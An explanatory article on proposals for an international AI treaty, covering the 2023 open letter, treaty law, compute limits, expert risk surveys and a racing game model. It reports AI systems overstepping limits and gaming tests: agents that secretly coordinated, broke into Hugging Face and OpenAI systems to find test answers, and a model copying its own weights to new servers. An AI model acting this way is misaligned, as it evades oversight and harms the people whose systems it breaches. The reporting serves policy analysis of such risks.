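# Calls for an international treaty on advanced AI: the 2023 open letter and what such a treaty could contain

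## What a treaty is and what this one would regulate

Under an international treaty on advanced AI, states would accept legally binding limits on the most capable AI systems and on how companies and governments build them. No states have concluded one. The idea drew attention in October 2023, when researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty* (the 2023 treaty letter). It asked governments for limits on the computing power used to train a model, a joint safety laboratory, shared access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. Other researchers have drafted treaty texts. All of these proposals depend on ordinary treaty law and on facts about how developers make AI models.

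### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. For example, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only set out aspirations. The test is whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, and that can be hard to establish afterwards.

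A treaty usually passes through four stages. First, negotiators agree on a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it; in a smaller negotiation, every participant must consent. Representatives then sign the treaty. Signing a major treaty does not yet bind a state to it, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. In the third stage, ratification, the state consents to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. In the United States, approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

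The last stage is entry into force. The treaty normally sets the condition, most often a fixed number of ratifications, and some treaties also require that states of a certain category be among those that ratify. This clause would matter a great deal for AI, because fifty countries without a large AI industry could otherwise bring a treaty into force that would limit almost nothing.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify breaking it. A state that does not join has no obligations under it. Companies are not parties either, so each government has to write the treaty's rules into national law before they bind developers.

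Under the United Nations convention, a state joining an AI treaty could attach a reservation exempting itself from a provision, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose. An amendment would bind only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The 2023 treaty letter calls for limits on computing power that fall over time as algorithms improve. Drafters would therefore have to include a procedure for changing the limits, or every reduction would need fresh consent from each state.

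### Voluntary commitments and framework conventions

A voluntary commitment is a declaration, code or pledge that no one is legally bound to keep. Governments like such commitments because they need no ratification and leaving them breaks no law. Much of the international work on AI takes this form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports a common complaint among researchers that existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. It describes such risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts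 of it into law.

A state that breaks a treaty violates a legal obligation to the other parties and gives them grounds for a formal claim, whereas a government that drops a pledge faces embarrassment at most. This difference is easy to overstate, because states do break treaties and pledges can change behaviour.

Some advocates favour a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Matz-Lück (2009) points out in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* that the form has no legal definition, but such treaties typically state objectives, make broad commitments and set up a general system of governance. The standard examples come from environmental law. States agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances two years later, in the Montreal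 Protocol. The UN climate convention has 197 parties and, according to an explainer from the London university LSE, sets no concrete targets of its own.

A convention followed by protocols is attractive for AI because states could agree on aims and set up a treaty body while scientists still argue about where the limits should lie. But this would delay the limits, because each protocol is a separate treaty that needs its own negotiation. A protocol also binds only the states that consent to it, so a government could join the convention, take part in its meetings and never accept a limit.

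### How a frontier model is made and released

The treaty proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes on its training examples. Because a model's skills emerge from this process, developers cannot fully predict them, which is one reason some proposals would regulate training as well as the finished model.

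Most of the computing happens in pre-training. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images or other data, then run the model through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

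In post-training, the next stage, developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers. This takes less computing and more human labour than the stage before. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around several models, including GPT-5.

A developer can let outsiders use a trained model in two main ways. The first is through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. The second is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Open-weight models help researchers and poorer organisations, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody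 can recall them after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Any treaty rule on dangerous open-weight models would therefore have to take effect before publication.

Companies also use some models internally, and outsiders know little about how. A treaty that covered only products on sale would not apply to these models.

### Why regulators look at compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. An estimate of the total needs only the number of chips, their actual speed and the length of the run. Suppose that 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days,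 or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is over three times the level at which the EU's AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk. Raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computing.

Regulators have two reasons to care about this number. The first is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute therefore works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The second is that compute is practical to regulate. Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Scholefield and colleagues quote, call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Tens of thousands of chips in one hall are hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, and an inspector can count the chips. The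 supply chain is also narrow. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Training data and algorithms are harder to regulate, because data quality has no standard measure and an algorithm can be sent by email.

Compute is still only a proxy for danger, and it is becoming a less accurate one. Scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. Experts disagree on whether a threshold should count these kinds of compute. Developers can also train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model, but it spreads advanced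 abilities to people who could never afford the original training run.

The expense keeps the field small. The same report's table of general-purpose AI gives twelve examples of language systems. Five come from Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu), three from American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and one each from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. The table lists examples and does not rank them, so it is only a rough guide to who leads. Still, China and the United States have jurisdiction over the developers of eight of the twelve systems, which makes a treaty look more manageable but also means it would be nearly useless without both countries.

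### The three dangers

The 2023 treaty letter names misuse, systemic risks and loss of control.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A criminal group might, for example, use a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a power grid and then shut the grid down. Content Engine LLC's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, a copy of the letter's press release, mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the engineering of bioweapons. There is already evidence for the cyber risk. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair their code, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

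Systemic risks arise when very many people and firms use AI and the combined effect harms society, even if no one intends it. For example, employers might stop hiring junior writers because software produces the first drafts. In EU law, the term instead refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. Treaty proposals offer little against systemic risks in the first sense, so Scholefield and colleagues leave these risks out of their review. A limit on training compute seems unlikely to protect junior writers except by slowing AI down altogether.

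Loss of control, the most disputed of the three dangers, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An agent might copy its own weights to servers that its developer cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop it. In a crude laboratory version of this, a model that had the opportunity copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape control, though the relevant abilities were improving. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen. Some think it could end in human extinction, and that possibility, more than the other two dangers, leads people to propose banning some training runs outright.

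### Two institutions that the proposals borrow from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Under agreements with individual states, its inspectors also check that civilian nuclear material is not used to make weapons.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva. A group of European states founded it in 1954, and its member states fund it together. Scientists from around the world share its particle accelerators, which few countries would have paid for alone, and publish their results openly.

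## The open letter of October 2023

The treaty letter came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit. Scientists and technology executives had already issued several warnings about AI that year. This one stands out because its signatories asked for a treaty and outlined its contents.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter is brief. It begins with the dangers, which the signatories sort into misuse, systemic risks and loss of control, and it calls on governments everywhere to respond by negotiating and ratifying a treaty. To show that the worry is widespread, the signatories point to earlier warnings from scientists and claim that half of AI researchers see more than a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. (The survey behind that figure supports a slightly weaker claim.)

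The treaty's main purpose would be to stop the "unchecked escalation" of AI capabilities without losing the benefits. Because the aim is to stop only "unchecked" escalation, a treaty could meet it either by letting models improve slowly under supervision or by freezing them at their present level for decades. People with quite different views could therefore sign the letter.

The signatories then suggest four components. In one, governments would set global limits on the compute used to train any single model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. For instance, if algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a limit would have to halve every year to keep the permitted capabilities constant. The letter gives no figure for the limit.

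Countries would pool resources and expertise in a joint laboratory, the "CERN for AI Safety", to do safety research and develop safe AI, so its staff would presumably build models as well as study them.

"Safe APIs" would give outsiders access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits. The rationale is that a country that can already use a good model has less reason to join a dangerous race to build its own.

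Finally, an international commission would monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for civilian nuclear material. The signatories do not say what would happen to a state caught breaking the rules.

As a next step, the open letter calls for a working group with broad international support to draft a blueprint for the treaty. This is a much smaller request than the treaty, because a government could agree to it without accepting any limit on its own companies.

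The press release, which Content Engine LLC republished, differs somewhat from the letter. It still includes ensuring the benefits of AI for all among the treaty's aims, but it lists only three components and leaves out safe APIs, which would share those benefits most directly. A reader in a country with no leading AI company would therefore have seen many limits in the proposal and little about access. The release also describes the compute limits without mentioning that they would fall over time. It is more specific about the working group, which it calls on governments to set up at the UK summit.

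The release also cites a poll in nine countries for the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Most people in each country shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI systems and about the misuse of these systems for cyberattacks and bioweapons. These results don't show whether the same people would want a treaty.

### Who organised it and who signed

Tolga Bilge led the initiative. He was a British superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) and a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen in Norway. He was also the lead author of the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), an early blueprint for such a treaty.

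The release names four other members of the team. Eli Lifland had co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, and Molly Hickman was a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute. Jonathan Mann was a cybersecurity architect, and Siméon Campos had co-founded SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks and on European technical standards. Three of the five came from forecasting, and the release describes none of them as a lawyer or diplomat.

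The signatories had more standing. Bengio had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yi Zeng had recently briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Bart Selman was a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had testified in the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark also signed, as did Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

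Two signatories held positions at leading AI companies: Victoria Krakovna, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member at Anthropic. So the idea had some support inside the industry, but the release lists no company as a signatory.

Three of the twelve notable signatories listed (Tegmark, Krakovna and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn) had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks and had organised an earlier open letter that spring. Yi Zeng is the only one of the twelve whom the release places in China, and none was a serving government official. The letter therefore had scientific prestige and a signatory in China, but it didn't show that any state was interested in a treaty.

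### How the signatories' own views differ

Seven people, Bilge among them, gave statements for the press release, and they don't all want the same thing.

Bengio asks governments to agree that companies should have to show that their frontier systems are safe once these exceed "some level of computational capability". If the level were 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could still use ten times as much if it demonstrated safety, whereas a compute cap would forbid this whatever evidence the company offered. Under Bengio's rule, the dispute would be about what counts as demonstrating safety. He also asks governments to agree that research into safety and ethics is urgent.

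Marcus is interested in the laboratory. He allows that "no letter is perfect" but likes the call for concrete action. He says he has wanted a CERN for AI since 2017, because he thinks AI may never become trustworthy without deep international collaboration. This is partly a complaint about the quality of existing AI, and someone could share it without caring much about extinction.

Selman worries that commercial incentives push companies to release more capable systems quickly, before the risks are well understood. He wants countries to agree on ways to control them. Eleanor "Nell" Watson, president of the European Responsible AI Office, wants strong new international institutions to restrain the excesses of AI development.

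Bilge wants the United States and China to put aside their differences and build robust regulations. Yi Zeng wants the major powers, leading researchers and industry to go first, and he puts more weight than Bilge does on sharing knowledge of how to develop AI safely, so that no country is left behind.

Odlum argues that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have set enforceable and verifiable rules for dangerous technologies, and that an AI treaty lacks only political will. However, the biological weapons convention has no inspectorate, so it is a poor model for the compliance commission he was endorsing.

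None of the seven mentions safe APIs, and only Bengio mentions compute. The signatures are good evidence that these people wanted binding international action on AI, but weak evidence that each of them backed all four components.

### Do half of AI researchers see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe?

The letter's claim about researchers goes back to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a 17% response rate.

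In one question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it 0%.

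The letter changes the survey's "at least 10%" to "more than 10%". This matters because people who guess at probabilities favour round numbers, so many of the 48% may have answered exactly 10%. The letter also omits the assumption that such machines will exist. It treats "extremely bad" as extinction or something close to it, although some respondents could have had other disasters in mind.

AI Impacts also asked about extinction more directly, putting each question to a random subset of about 150 to 160 people. The median probability given for AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome as a result of humans failing to control AI.

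These two answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story may feel more plausible. Either way, the estimates are imprecise, and a change in wording can double them.

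If the median is 10%, at most half of the respondents can have answered more than 10%. So none of the three questions quite supports the letter's claim, though the one about failing to control AI comes close. It would be more accurate to say that about half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines come to outperform people at everything. This claim is weaker, but it would hardly have hurt the letter's case.

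A median of 5% means that when the researchers' estimates are ranked, the middle one is a 5% chance of disaster. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains.

### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The results came out in 2024, too late to be used in the letter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports that the survey's general question about extinction or severe disempowerment drew 1,321 responses, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

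AI Impacts surveyed researchers for its newest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

| Survey taken | Researchers in the survey | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean |
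|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

The median doubled between the last two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. If most people choose between 5% and 10% and few answer 7%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next, so the doubling does not show that researchers became twice as worried. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%. The letter's claim therefore looks slightly better supported by the newer data than it was in 2023, but it should still be worded as "at least".

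Critics have questioned whether these surveys represent the whole field or only the researchers who were already concerned. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, part of a movement whose donors have supported campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Some researchers suspect that this influenced how the questions were framed. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it wrote to every author it could reach at the chosen venues, obscured the topic in the invitation and paid people to respond. It also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered.

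Obscuring the topic in the invitation keeps researchers from declining because of it. It doesn't remove any bias from the wording of the questions, and nobody knows how the nine in ten who didn't respond to the latest round would have answered.

The Harvard study shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. Before a public event on AI risk, the audience gave a median answer of about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the study's question also differed slightly from the survey's.

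The AI Impacts surveys probably have another kind of bias. They find respondents through published papers, and frontier companies have been publishing less at the venues the surveys use, so their staff are likely to be underrepresented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't make up for the shortage of frontier company staff in the surveys.

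Knowledge of the subject may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

In the latest survey, 34% of researchers said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Only 9% chose "much slower", up from 5%. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety. These views fit the letter's proposal for a joint laboratory far better than its proposed compute limits.

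Extinction isn't the main worry for most researchers. Portfolio reports that 83% considered AI's help in spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words. These findings are compatible with the letter's figure, since a person can give a danger a 10% chance and still rank it low among daily worries. But they mean the figure can't be used as a measure of support for a treaty.

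### The other appeals of 2023

The treaty letter was one of at least six prominent appeals that year, and several people took part in more than one.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised a letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Bengio signed it. The companies could have paused without a treaty by agreeing among themselves, but they didn't. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued and that later systems far surpassed the original GPT-4.

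In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no demand that anyone could check. Scientists and the heads of leading AI companies both signed it, which would have been much harder to achieve if the text had limited what companies may do.

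In DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Bengio warned more specifically that someone might give an AI a malicious goal, or describe a harmless goal so badly that the system draws the wrong conclusion. An AI might also choose intermediate goals that help with its task but do too much harm. In the longer term, he thought, something like evolutionary pressure could favour AI systems that protect their own survival. He recommended more technical and political research on safety, and five months later he was supporting a treaty.

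In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he favoured an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. This would be much like the letter's compliance commission, but he did not propose the rules that the agency would enforce. States, rather than a secretary-general, would have to create an agency with powers of inspection, and since the IAEA rests on a treaty, a similar body for AI would probably need one too.

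Two more appeals came in October. Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that the participants wanted countries to work together and urged research and new policies to prevent unacceptable risks. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the organisers wanted to build a shared understanding of those risks and inform talks between governments.

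Yi Zeng and Tegmark signed both the treaty letter and the statement from this meeting, according to the list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yi Zeng also signed statements from later dialogues in Beijing and Venice. A treaty would need both China and the West, so continuing meetings between their scientists may have been more useful in practice than another petition, although scientists can't commit their governments.

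Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published the other October text, a paper called *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and asked governments to build institutions that can oversee frontier models. Much of this could be done under national law. A later version appeared in May 2024 with 25 authors from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. In announcing it, the University of Oxford (2024) warned that the world lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness, including with autonomous systems.

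Of these six appeals, only the treaty letter made a binding agreement between states its central demand. Others soon took up the idea. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft treaty, the Miotti-Wasil draft, which borrows some principles from TAISC and from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The large public appeals moved in the same direction more slowly. In September 2025, about 200 experts and public figures called for international red lines, or outright bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a binding treaty as the last of several suggested steps, after governments draft the red lines and global forums endorse them. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence,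 a more drastic demand than anything in the 2023 treaty letter.

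## The argument for a binding treaty

All the calls for a treaty assume that governments have to act together and bind themselves. That assumption is the conclusion of an argument with five steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders.
2. Competition pushes developers and states to take risks they would rather avoid.
3. If one state holds back, others soon undo the effect.
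4. Voluntary commitments give way under competition.
5. So states need limits that are mutual, binding and checkable.

The 2023 treaty letter is too short to defend each step of its argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, give much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their proposal (the MIRI draft) includes a full treaty text meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

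### A danger that crosses borders

Scher and colleagues start from the fact that a model's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody can set its goals by hand. Companies already struggle to stop their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks. If they can't solve these problems now, they are unlikely to solve harder ones before they build a system that outperforms people at everything. If that system had the wrong goals, it could disempower people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it.

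The argument for a treaty doesn't depend on an exact probability of extinction. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues think even this would be unacceptable, because societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from records of equipment failures, whereas the 10% comes from imprecise opinion surveys. But governments can't wait for similar records on extinction, because they would come too late to prevent it.

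There is now some evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately and offline found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

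Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

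Humans can lose control of an AI that means no harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he is probably right. But Bengio had warned in 2023 that an AI with a harmless goal might choose harmful intermediate steps, and these agents did so. National borders would not have stopped them, since they needed only an internet connection.

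The incident is much weaker evidence of extinction risk. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. People could still stop these agents, but took about a week to notice that they needed to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has inside knowledge, but this is only a forecast.

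Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI is exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because firms and institutions had to adapt. In their view, intelligence alone does not give a system power over the world, and people can limit that power with familiar tools such as audits, restricted access and fail-safes. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than try to stop the technology from spreading, because they think that would concentrate it in a few hands.

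The July incident partly supports them. Axios reports that a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on 27 June and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Better ordinary security might well have prevented the break-in. But the break-in was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. Scher and colleagues also doubt that resilience is enough. With some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defence, and attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win.

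Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, objects on different grounds. He thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If so, governments would be negotiating a ban on something that current methods can't produce. His view does little to ease the worry about cyberattacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need general human-level intelligence, but it weakens the case for banning large training runs outright. If he is right, a treaty might also be harder to enforce, since Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a different method succeeded with far less computing.

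### Competition and risk

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the probability is fixed. This raises the question of why companies that fear a catastrophe would not be careful.

Competition is the usual explanation for why people build a technology they consider dangerous. According to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), companies hope that automating human labour will win them a share of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year. Governments see a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons and fear that a rival will get there first. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race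 because it would happen without him anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a rival company or country could overtake them.

Competition could also make companies safer, if customers avoid products they don't trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says his company tried to start a "race to the top" in which firms compete on safety. He still defends that approach but no longer thinks it is enough, and he wants the industry to slow down. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's carelessness is due to competition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.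 The executives may have been rushing to beat rivals, or they may have misjudged the danger.

Besides, some companies are not reluctant. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Meta and the AI chip designer Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed. If they consider the risk small, competition isn't forcing them to do something they would rather avoid. A treaty would have to restrain them against their will, whereas Amodei says he would welcome coordination.

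### A worked example with two states

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how two states could end up racing even though both would be better off if neither did. Each state chooses whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth +10 to itself and −10 to the other. If both race or both hold back, neither gains a lead. Each state would lose L in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 10% if both race, 6% if only one does and 1% if neither does.

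The expected result for each state is the value of the lead, if any, minus the probability of catastrophe times L:

- Both race: −0.10L for each.
- Only one races: 10 − 0.06L for the racer and −10 − 0.06L for the other.
- Neither races: −0.01L for each.

If the other state holds back, racing is better when 10 − 0.06L is greater than −0.01L, which is true when L is below 200. If the other state races, racing is better when −0.10L is greater than −10 − 0.06L, which is true when L is below 250. So whatever the other does, each state does best by racing when L is below 200 and by holding back when L is above 250. Between 200 and 250, each does best by doing the same as the other.

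| Cost of catastrophe (L) | Both race (each) | One races: the racer | One races: the other | Neither races (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | +4 | −16 | −1 |
| 220 | −22 | −3.2 | −23.2 | −2.2 |
| 300 | −30 | −8 | −28 | −3 |

When L is 100, both states race and each ends up with −10, although each would have had −1 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because a state that breaks the promise while the other keeps it gets +4. The treaty therefore has to include penalties. Racing is better than holding back by 5 points if the other state holds back and by 6 if it races, so a penalty of more than 6, if it were certain to be imposed, would make holding back the better choice in either case. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 12.

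At 220, a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too (−2.2) than by racing (−3.2). If the other races, however, holding back gives it −23.2, slightly worse than the −22 it would get by racing too. A state therefore does better by holding back if it is more than about 55% confident that the other will do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence even without any punishment.

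If L is 300, neither state should race, even if the other holds back. If they race anyway, it is because they underestimate the danger. Two governments that both wrongly believe L is 100 will race, and each will lose 30 on average instead of 3. In this case, a treaty must mainly give both states the same information about the danger, for example through joint research and prompt reports of incidents like the one in July.

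No government knows the true value of L, and two governments may well estimate it differently. An American president might put it at 300 and a Chinese leader at 100, or the reverse. A treaty that relied on information alone would not stop a leader who still thought racing was worthwhile, so drafters should include penalties and inspections too.

The model's results also depend on how dangerous advanced AI is, which is disputed. If all three probabilities were ten times lower, the two thresholds would rise to 2,000 and 2,500, and racing would be the best choice even when a catastrophe was very harmful. Mutual restraint would still be better for both sides, but by only 0.9 points at L = 100, and expensive inspections under a treaty might outweigh that gain.

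The model does not include countries that build no frontier AI systems, although they would bear the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of gaining the lead. Two racing states have no reason to take these countries' losses into account unless other countries can pressure them.

### Restraint by one state

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause covering only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another developer reached the same level.

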